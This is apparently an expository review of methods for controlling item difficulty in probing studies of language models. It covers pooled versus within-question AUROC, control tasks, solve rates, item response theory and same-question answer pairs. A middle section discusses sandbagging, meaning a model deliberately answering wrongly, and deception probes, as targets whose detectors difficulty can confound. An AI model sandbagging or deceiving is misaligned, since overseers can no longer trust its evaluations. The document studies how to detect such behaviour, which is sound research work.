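# Controlling for item difficulty in probing studies of language models

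## How a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long, called a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer to a question is correct. Training the probe does not change the language model.

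Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns the score w · h + b. A higher score means the label is more likely to apply. Researchers usually take the success of such a simple rule as evidence that the hidden states carry a particular property, the target signal.

Training a probe requires contrastive examples, some with the property and some without it, that are otherwise as alike as possible. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one such set, built from yes/no questions about elementary facts and an instruction to give the wrong answer. The researchers write both possible answers into the model's reply and label each by whether it is factually correct. The probe is then tested on held-out examples. If a dataset contains several answers to one question, they must all go in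 either the training set or the test set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier results on the same model were too high because examples built from the same source item appeared in both sets.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pooled AUROC compares examples from all questions together. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, a linear probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had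 written any code. That hidden state may encode an estimate of how the attempt will go, or it may only encode how hard the task is.

### Difficulty as a confounder

A confounder is a variable that affects both the label and the hidden states, and so can make a probe succeed without the target signal. Difficulty, meaning how likely a given person or model is to answer an item wrongly, fits this description closely. It affects behaviour because on harder questions a model makes more errors, hedges more and more often produces something odd, such as an answer that never finishes. It also affects the hidden states, because the model has processed the question, and the question's length, topic and structure leave traces there. Hidden states and errors therefore correlate, even if nothing in the hidden states concerns the correctness of the particular answer. Training a probe means searching for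 whatever correlates with the label, so the probe can rely on this correlation as easily as any other. Kirin compares such a probe to a teacher who predicts failure on every hard problem and is often right without watching the student.

Harder questions lead to more errors almost by definition, and there is good empirical evidence that difficulty also affects hidden states. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, rated from the results of human contestants, the best probe's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order throughout). The correlation reached 0.81 on competitive programming problems, but only 0.58 on school mathematics problems whose ratings came from the performance of other language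 models. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a linear direction for difficulty in the hidden states.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared human difficulty with the model's own solve rate, the share of its repeated attempts at a question that are correct. Before the model had written anything, probes recovered human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and solve rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. A plain statistical model of the words in the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of this information is available from the question's wording.

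Probes that recognise hard questions can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs to send each question to a suitable model, and on one mathematics benchmark they matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. An estimate of difficulty suits that purpose, but it is a problem when a study presents the same estimate as evidence of something else.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each, 500 easy and 500 hard. It gets 90% of the easy questions right (450 correct, 50 incorrect) and 40% of the hard ones (200 correct, 300 incorrect). A probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard, and scores every easy question 1 and every hard question 0.

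There are 650 correct and 350 incorrect answers, which make 227,500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. These pairs fall into four groups.

| Correct answer is to | Incorrect answer is to | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 135,000 | 1 |
| an easy question | an easy question | 22,500 | ½ |
| a hard question | a hard question | 60,000 | ½ |
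| a hard question | an easy question | 10,000 | 0 |

The credits add up to 176,250, and dividing by 227,500 gives a pooled AUROC of about 0.77. Within the easy questions, and again within the hard ones, every score is the same, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Many readers would accept the pooled figure as respectable for a correctness probe, even though its scores do not distinguish which of the 500 hard questions the model got right.

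The figure of 0.77 also depends on the choice of questions. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and solve rates of p and q, this two-valued score has an AUROC of

½ + (p − q) / (2(p + q)(2 − p − q)).

If the model gets 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, the same probe's score rises to 0.88. If the model does equally well on both, the score falls to 0.5. A benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty therefore inflates the score of a probe of this kind.

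Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the point in general form. Let λ be the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

A score that depends only on the question is constant within each question, so its within-question part is always 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports this for several published detectors of false statements, which assign one score per question. If a study collects only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled figure consists entirely of comparisons between different questions. The programming study above collected one attempt per task. Its probe also read the hidden state before the attempt began, so it could not have separated two attempts at the same task even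 if the study had collected them.

On real data the effect can be larger than in the example. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and scored each solution by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. Most problems had only one other attempt. This score uses neither the question's text nor the solution being scored, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes on internal states. Bulut also rebuilt one such probe, which read the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 when solutions were pooled across problems and 0.496 within problems, although the two figures come from different evaluation sets.

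### Which signals are at risk

Item difficulty can confound a probe for any signal that correlates with the model's competence, most obviously correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers a benchmark that combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the end of the model's training data. Correctness then nearly coincides with the age of the fact, so a correctness probe may detect little more than that a question mentions 2025. To correct for this, the study added obscure older facts, which the model gets wrong although it has probably seen them in training.

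Tests of self-knowledge, meaning a model's awareness of what it knows, have a similar weakness. A model that expresses doubt whenever a question looks hard will express it on roughly the right questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that this behaviour may make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge.

Measures of confidence show the same pattern. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of computing a model's certainty from its next-token probabilities. In all five models they examined, each measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at identifying the right answer among several to the same question. Some of the within-question results were close to chance.

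A model can fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, only on questions it could have answered correctly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a related principle from clinical tests for faked impairment. A person who cannot answer multiple-choice questions scores at chance, so scoring reliably below chance requires knowing the right answers in order to avoid them. Deliberate wrong answers therefore come mostly from questions that are easy for the model, while honest wrong answers come mostly from hard ones. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats telling the two apart as essential for trustworthy evaluation. But a probe trained on both kinds of wrong answer can do this well by recognising easy questions, without any information about the model's intention.

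The same problem applies to deception, since a lie, unlike an honest mistake, requires some grasp of the truth. The deception label can also end up marking false statements regardless of intent. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research that ascribes human-like motives to models, deception probes often fired on sarcasm, on replies to prompts that openly asked for wrong answers, and on characters who could not know better, such as a medieval peasant. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) hypothesises that one of its probes responds more to whether the stated facts are correct than to strategic deception. If so, anything that predicts errors, such as question difficulty, will also affect that probe's output.

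### Why random-label controls do not detect it

An older worry is that a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any assignment of labels, so its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model under study. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

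A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network learned arbitrary tags nearly as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

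Randomising the labels is a useful check on memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That claim is too strong when a confounder is present. In the worked example, if the 650 "correct" labels are assigned to the 1,000 questions at random, about 65% of both the easy and the hard questions receive the label. The score that separates easy from hard then has an AUROC of about 0.5, compared with 0.77 on the real labels. The probe therefore passes the control by a margin of 0.27 while using only difficulty. Randomising the labels removes their link to difficulty as well as their link to the target signal, so the comparison cannot show which of the two the probe was using.

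Testing on held-out questions does not solve this problem either. It stops a probe from scoring better by memorising individual training questions, but hard test questions resemble hard training questions, so a probe that detects difficulty works just as well on the test set.

A control can detect the confounder if it preserves the confounder's link to the label. In the example, this means shuffling the real labels separately within the easy questions and within the hard ones, so that the easy questions keep their 450 "correct" labels and the hard ones their 200. The difficulty probe also scores 0.77 on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a different confounder, the position of a hidden state in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden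 state into another run leads to success, which happens more often with states from early positions. Shuffling the real labels among states at the same position left average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, so those probes use information beyond position.

*PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, reports a shuffled-label check and a comparison with a classifier that uses only an embedding of the text. One detector beat chance on two benchmarks but scored below the text classifier on both.

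### Three remedies in outline

A matched pair consists of two examples with different labels and equal, or nearly equal, difficulty. A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question match exactly in difficulty; a researcher can also pair different questions of similar difficulty, which takes more care. Matched-pair verification takes an effect found in unmatched data and retests it on matched pairs only. In the worked example, 82,500 of the 227,500 pairs would remain, and the difficulty probe would score 0.5 on them. In Kirin's experiment, on a synthetic logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 same-question pairs. Difficulty cannot explain that result, but the result doesn't show that the hidden states held information missing from the visible text, since a simple classifier of that text reached 75% on the same pairs.

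A researcher can instead let difficulty vary and measure how much the hidden states improve on a difficulty baseline, which is a predictor that uses only features of the question. Kirin found that hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over a baseline of token probabilities. With six features of the question in the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the depth of the proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the drop may come from a change in how the combined predictor handled its inputs.

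This approach is limited because it removes only as much difficulty as the baseline captures. The programming study's 0.881 is well above the 0.657 for prompt length alone, but length may be a poor measure of difficulty. In the competition mathematics data of Lugoloobi and colleagues, question length had a correlation of only 0.15 with human difficulty. If programming tasks are at all similar, a length baseline leaves most of the confounder in place.

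Crossing selects cases in which difficulty and correctness predict opposite results. In the worked example, these are the 200 hard questions that the model got right and the 50 easy ones that it got wrong. On this subset, the difficulty probe ranks every wrong answer above every correct one, so its AUROC is 0, whereas a probe that tracks correctness should stay above 0.5. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses this design for a different rival variable, the model's own verdict on its answer, and compares correct answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses.

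Crossing requires enough conflict cases, which are often scarce and untypical of the model's ordinary output. Some datasets have none. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and gives the example of a model that lies whenever it is told to and never otherwise, so that "told to deceive" and "lied" are the same label on every trial. No analysis of such data can separate the two, so the researcher has to collect different examples.

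## What difficulty means and how to measure it

Matching different questions, building a difficulty baseline and crossing difficulty with correctness all require a measure of how hard each question is. "Difficulty" can mean at least four things in this literature:

- **Difficulty for people** is how likely a given group of people is to get the question wrong.
- **Difficulty for models in general** is how likely a large and varied set of language models is to get it wrong.
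- **Difficulty for the model under study** is how likely that one model is to get it wrong, which equals one minus its true solve rate.
- **Uncertainty on one attempt** is how evenly the model distributes probability over possible next tokens at some point in a particular answer. Researchers usually compute it as entropy, which is zero when a single token has all the probability.

These can differ for the same question, as an example from ARC, a set of school science questions, shows. A ball is rolling on the ground, and a force pushes it in the direction in which it is already moving. The options include that the ball speeds up and that it keeps the same speed. The question is labeled third-grade, so most people should find it easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the ARC questions by the answers of 5,611 language models, and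 this one fell in the hardest tenth. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. The question is therefore hard for models in general, but it could still be easy for the model under study if that model answers it correctly every time. Another model might choose the wrong answer, "same speed", in all twenty of its attempts, each time with nearly all its probability on that option. The question would be as hard as possible for that model, even though the model's uncertainty on any one attempt would be close to zero.

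Questions with advanced labels can also be easy for models. A question about a coating technique called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering is labeled postgraduate, but it was in the easiest tenth of questions for models. One of its answer options mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", which nearly paraphrases the technique's name.

Uncertainty is an unreliable substitute for the other three. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* reports correlations of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.18 in three models between labelled difficulty and the entropy at the first token of the answer.

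### Human ratings and examinee results

The share of examinees who get a question wrong directly measures how difficult it is for people. Measuring this share requires giving each question to a large group of real test-takers, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains, so few datasets include it. The competition mathematics part of *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of questions with standardised difficulty ratings, is an exception. That part contains about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with ratings based on the results of secondary-school students.

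Other benchmarks rely on human judgements of difficulty. MATH, a set of competition problems, has five difficulty levels, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes ratings that experts gave afterwards. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that such labels are costly to collect at scale and mainly reflect what people perceive as hard.

For a correctness probe, the larger problem is that human difficulty does not determine how often the model fails. Kordi and colleagues compared difficulty for models with school grade levels, expert ratings and similar measures, and most of the correlations were below 0.3. The correlations may be low partly because the human measures are crude, since a single grade level covers questions of very different difficulty.

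Lugoloobi and colleagues also found a gap between difficulty for a model and difficulty for human examinees. They trained probes to predict the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning, on AMC problems. The predictions correlated with human difficulty at about 0.65 on the lowest reasoning setting and about 0.45 on the highest. The model can therefore have quite different solve rates on two problems that students find equally hard.

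### The solve rate and its sampling error

The most relevant measure of difficulty for a correctness probe is the model's own true solve rate, p, which is the chance that one attempt is correct with the prompt and sampling settings fixed. If the model attempts two questions with the same p once each, their other features, such as length or topic, don't help predict which attempt will be correct. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models in general don't have this property.

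Researchers cannot observe p, so they sample k attempts and take the share that is correct. The standard error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / k).

At a true rate of 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.22 for 5 attempts, 0.18 for 8 and 0.07 for 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. With 8 attempts each, two questions that both have a true rate of 0.5 will have measured rates at least 0.25 apart about 45% of the time. Matching on such noisy rates also introduces bias.

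The estimate is especially misleading near the ends of the scale. A question with a true rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of producing no correct answer in 8 attempts. Putting the observed rate of 0 into the formula then gives a standard error of 0, even though 0 out of 8 is compatible with any true rate up to about 0.31 at the 95% level.

A solve rate is also specific to a model and its settings. In experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 86.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 92.0% at the highest. The rate also depends on how success is defined. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A researcher should therefore measure difficulty under the same conditions that produced the labelled answers.

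### Why the labelled answers must stay out of the solve rate

If a study samples eight attempts per question, computes the solve rate from all eight, and then uses one of them as the labelled example, the measure of difficulty includes that example's label.

Suppose every question in a dataset has a true solve rate of 0.5, so difficulty does not vary, and we estimate the solve rate from eight attempts, including the labelled one. The expected estimate is (1 + 3.5)/8, or 0.56, if the labelled attempt is correct, and 3.5/8, or 0.44, if it is incorrect. The estimate therefore predicts the label with an AUROC of about 0.70, even though all the questions are equally difficult. Including it in a difficulty baseline gives the baseline information about the label itself and makes the hidden states look less informative than they are.

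The same mistake distorts matching. Suppose two questions each have 4 correct attempts out of 8, and the labelled attempt is correct for the first question and incorrect for the second. Among the remaining seven attempts, the first question has 3 correct and the second has 4, so the two questions no longer match.

Leaving the labelled attempt out of the calculation solves the problem if each question contributes only one labelled answer. If a question contributes several, it introduces the opposite error. In a question with 4 correct attempts out of 8, every correct answer gets a success rate of 3/7 and every incorrect answer gets 4/7, so the lower rate identifies the correct answers. The safest design uses one batch of attempts to measure difficulty and a separate batch to label and probe.

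### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table that records who answered which question correctly. The common two-parameter version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. The discrimination parameter a controls how sharply that chance changes as θ moves past b. For a test-taker one unit below the question's difficulty, the chance is 0.27 if a is 1 and 0.05 if a is 3. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

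The test-takers can be people or language models. Easy2Hard-Bench applies IRT to students' results on its AMC problems and to language models' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A value of b therefore means little without a description of the test-takers.

If *a* is the same for every question, IRT reduces to the one-parameter or Rasch model. When every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as the share of language models that answered correctly. It improves on that share when different language models have answered different questions. *RIDE* (2025) objects that a raw error rate gives all language models equal weight, which IRT can avoid if *a* varies. In its own data, though, the raw error rate and an IRT difficulty fitted to 35 models' responses correlated similarly with human ratings.

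Researchers disagree about how many parameters to include. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT to the responses of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests on all eight rejected using a single discrimination value, a, for every item. The study found little benefit from going beyond two parameters. Kordi and colleagues chose the one-parameter version because versions with more parameters gave strange results. One of these, which allows even the best models to fail some of the time, placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

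IRT needs many test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. Difficulty rankings are more stable with a large pool. When Kordi and colleagues re-estimated their ranking from a random quarter of the models, the results correlated with the full ranking at 0.998 or higher. That quarter still contained more than 1,000 models, so a laboratory that tests a dozen can't count on the same stability.

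Even a precise estimate of b describes difficulty only for the group it was estimated from, and the model under study may have unusual strengths. Difficulty for other models is therefore more useful as a control for what any model could infer from the question than as a measure of difficulty for the model under study.

Errors in the answer key also distort measures of difficulty. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, found that about 1% of the GSM8K questions in their test set had flawed reference answers, and that these questions were 3.7 units harder than the rest. In the one-parameter model, a gap that size lowers a 50% chance of being marked correct to about 2%. These questions look extremely hard because the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong, and they also give a probe false labels.

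### What simple features miss

Collecting responses is expensive, so many studies use features of the question as proxies for difficulty: its length, the number of reasoning steps in a reference solution, or the depth of a proof. These features mostly correlate weakly with difficulty, and the correlations vary across datasets. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their MATH data contained only problems from the hardest of the five levels, which may have weakened some of these correlations.

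The length of a model's own reasoning is not a safe substitute either. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Predictors based on question length correlated with solve rates on the AMC problems at only 0.19 to 0.30.

Predictors that use the whole text are more accurate but still miss much of the variation in difficulty. Cui and colleagues estimated difficulty from the responses of thousands of models and used a language model to propose why some questions were harder. The explanations mostly concerned the work a question requires. One explanation for GSM8K was that later calculations depend on intermediate results. In a set of logic puzzles, questions that required ordering at least five entities were 1.4 units harder than the others. A count of proof steps might not capture this difference.

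Cui and colleagues then used the explanations to predict the difficulty of new questions, alone and together with a text classifier trained for the purpose. On GSM8K, the combination accounted for 47% of the variation in difficulty. On the logic puzzles, the classifier alone accounted for 65%. On Winogrande, a common-sense test that requires working out what a blank refers to, no predictor exceeded about 10%. Editing questions according to the explanations changed models' accuracy in the expected direction, so the explanations identify some real causes of difficulty.

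Text features also explain little of how difficult medical examination questions are for people. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites an earlier study of 12,038 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The full set of text features in that study had a correlation of 0.32 with difficulty, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation, and no single feature exceeded about 0.11. The paper also cites a counterexample from 5,170 primary-school mathematics and reading questions, where features defined by experts and rated by a language model reached a correlation of 0.87. Text features can work well where experts know what makes a question hard and can identify it in the text.

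A difficulty baseline made of length and a few similar features will therefore usually leave most of the variation for a probe to detect.

### Evidence that hidden states carry difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell ran the broadest test of whether a linear probe can recover difficulty, using 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 500 questions each from the AMC and GSM8K parts of Easy2Hard-Bench and also used its competitive programming problems. They collected hidden states at every layer, at the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. They then trained a separate probe for each layer and token position, with five-fold cross-validation over the questions.

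The correlations of 0.88 for the AMC problems and 0.58 for GSM8K come from the best of the 60 models. The lowest were 0.82 and 0.37, so even small models carried information about human difficulty. Choosing the best of many probes without a separate test set somewhat inflates these correlations. The inflation seems small, because Lugoloobi and colleagues later obtained similar correlations on 2,975 AMC problems they had held out for a single final test.

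Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with reinforcement learning. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes the more successful ones more likely. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for the GSM8K ratings lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. With the overall trend over training removed, checkpoints with better human-difficulty probes tended to have higher test accuracy, and checkpoints with better GSM8K probes tended to have lower test accuracy.

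Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that human ratings provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning amplifies, whereas ratings derived from models become misaligned as models improve. The evidence for this contrast is limited. The two sets of ratings belong to different questions, and GSM8K's school problems may cover a narrower range of difficulty, which lowers correlations. The GSM8K ratings also depend partly on human judgement, because Kordi and colleagues report that Easy2Hard-Bench selected models whose rankings best matched it. The main reinforcement-learning result comes from a single training run, whose successive checkpoints are not independent observations.

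The later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues removes the first of these problems. On the same AMC questions, human difficulty was still much easier to decode than the model's own solve rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation for the solve rate also fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned more. Sampling error may explain part of this, since they used only five attempts per question for that model. It explains less for two Qwen models, where the correlation was still only 0.64 with 50 attempts per question.

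A high correlation can also reflect something other than difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* trained probes on problems from *DeepMath-103K* (2025), a mathematics dataset whose difficulty levels the study describes as human-annotated. The study then controlled for first-token entropy, prompt length and topic. It also applied the probes, without retraining, to 500 MATH problems and computed the correlation within each of seven subjects.

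| Model | DeepMath, no controls | DeepMath, with controls | MATH, average within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The controls removed at least half of the correlation in every model. Prompt length can explain little of the drop, because its correlation with difficulty was at most 0.25. For the Llama model, entropy was also only weakly related to difficulty, so most of that model's drop probably comes from topic. If the harder levels contain more problems from advanced fields, a probe can predict the level by detecting the field. But topic cannot be the whole explanation, because a probe that detected only the subject would score about zero within subjects on MATH.

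It is less clear whether models use this information. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the "easy" direction of their probe, which shortened its answers and improved its accuracy. They tried this on only one model and caution that the effect may be specific to it. But difficulty can confound a probe even if the model doesn't use information about difficulty to produce its answer, because the probe can still rely on that information.

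## Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty without having to measure it. This avoids relying on the measures described so far, which are all noisy, incomplete or specific to some other group of test-takers. If a model answers a question several times and gets it right only sometimes, its correct and incorrect answers share the question's wording, length, topic and true solve rate.

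### Building the pairs

1. Sample k answers to each question, keeping the prompt and the sampling settings fixed.
2. Label each answer as correct or incorrect, with a rule decided in advance for answers that never finish.
3. Keep the mixed questions, meaning those with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.
4. Pair each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question. If c of the k answers are correct, the question gives c(k − c) pairs.
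5. Split the data by question into a training set and a test set.
6. Train the probe, score both answers in every test pair, and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, counting ties as half. This share is the within-question win rate, and chance is 50%.
7. Compute a confidence interval by drawing whole questions at random with replacement, many times over, and recalculating the win rate for each draw.

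The split in step 5 matters because answers to the same question tend to have the same label, so a probe can use what it learned about a question in training to predict the labels of that question's other answers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* measured this effect with ten answers per question. Randomly assigning three quarters of the answers to training puts about 94% of the questions on both sides of the split. Every trained detector in the study scored higher with this split than with a split by question, and the gains ranged from less than 1 point of pooled AUROC to more than 13. One detector, HARP, scored 81.0% on one benchmark with a split by answer, which its released code uses, and 67.7% with a split by question.

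Step 7 draws questions rather than pairs because pairs from the same question are not independent. Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs from only ten answers. If the probe scores one incorrect answer far too high, it can get all five pairs containing that answer wrong. An interval calculated as if the 25 pairs were independent will usually be too narrow.

Definitions of the win rate vary slightly. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) pools all pairs, so questions with more pairs have more influence. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) computes the share for each question and then averages over questions. Neither formula gives credit for ties, so a score that depends only on the question would get 0 instead of 50%. This makes little difference for a probe, whose scores rarely tie, but it can matter for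 a confidence rating with only a few possible values.

### What cancels and what does not

For two answers A and B with hidden states h_A and h_B, the difference between a linear probe's scores is

(w · h_A + b) − (w · h_B + b) = w · (h_A − h_B).

Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part u that comes from the question and a part v that comes from the answer. Both answers have the same u, so their probe scores differ by w · (v_A − v_B), where w is the probe's weight vector. The question's length, topic and difficulty may all be in u, and the probe may weight them heavily, but they don't affect which answer scores higher.

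A researcher can train the probe on single answers and compare their scores afterwards, or train it directly on the differences h_A − h_B. The second version, the difference probe, has no constant term, so swapping A and B only reverses the sign of its score. It therefore cannot favour an answer for being listed first. Kirin adopted it after an earlier pairwise scorer had learned that bias.

Training on differences can also help a probe find the direction for correctness. A probe trained on single answers from many questions may learn mostly to predict difficulty and estimate that direction poorly. Its win rate could then be near 50% even if the hidden states contain a signal for correctness.

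The cancellation also depends on how the researcher summarises the hidden states. Suppose the probe's input is an average over all tokens in the prompt and the answer, and the prompt has 100 tokens. The prompt then makes up 67% of the average for a 50-token answer but only 33% for a 200-token answer. The question's part no longer cancels, and the probe can use what is left to detect answer length. Reading the same number of tokens from each answer avoids this.

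Two answers to the same question differ in many other ways, including length, format, token probabilities and whether the answer finished. The model's own assessment of each answer can also differ, and Lu uses same-question pairs to separate that assessment from correctness. Holding the question constant therefore removes difficulty as an explanation but does not show which feature of the answer the probe detects.

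### Why a pooled score hides the result

Suppose there are N questions, each with k answers, of which c are correct. This gives Nc correct and N(k − c) incorrect answers, which form N²c(k − c) pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Only Nc(k − c) of these pairs, or 1 in N, are within a question. The share is even smaller if the number of correct answers varies between questions. With 500 questions it is at most 0.2%, so improving within-question ranking from chance to perfect would, on its own, add at most 0.001 to the pooled AUROC.

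A confidence measure is perfectly calibrated if its values equal the true success rates. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a measure can do this just by separating easy questions from hard ones, as in the earlier worked example, and still be useless for choosing among several answers to the same question.

They found a milder version of this in real models. They sampled 30 solutions per question from nine models on four reasoning benchmarks and weighted each solution's vote by the model's confidence in it. They measured how many fewer solutions this method needed than an ordinary majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

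| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Within-question win rate | Fewer solutions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution's tokens | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The measure with the lowest calibration error was the worst at telling a correct solution from an incorrect one to the same question, and it also saved the least. Ranking the four measures by win rate gave the same order as ranking them by savings. Four averages are a small sample, but the result shows that a measure can look excellent across questions and still be nearly useless for comparing answers to the same question.

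### Kirin's study of early reasoning

Kirin used same-question pairs to test whether a model's hidden states early in its reasoning can predict a wrong answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times instead of the usual once. The probe's input was the output of three layers on all four loops, averaged over tokens, which gave 24,576 numbers per answer.

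The main task, Horizon Logic, consists of synthetic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few facts and rules and then a statement, which the solver has to classify as true, false or unknown. Puzzles have a proof depth of 2 to 4, meaning how many times the solver has to apply a rule to reach the answer. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle.

In earlier versions of the paper, the probe read the model's reasoning up to the line that announces the final answer. An audit found that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of the answers, so the probe could have been checking a stated conclusion instead of predicting one. The November 2026 version therefore uses only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, and excludes answers in which a detector finds a conclusion within those tokens. Kirin chose the cut-off without looking at the labels.

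The pooled results came from two sets of puzzles. Token confidence, the usual baseline, consists of the average and the lowest log-probability across the 48 tokens.

| Puzzles and baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
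| Second set, token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

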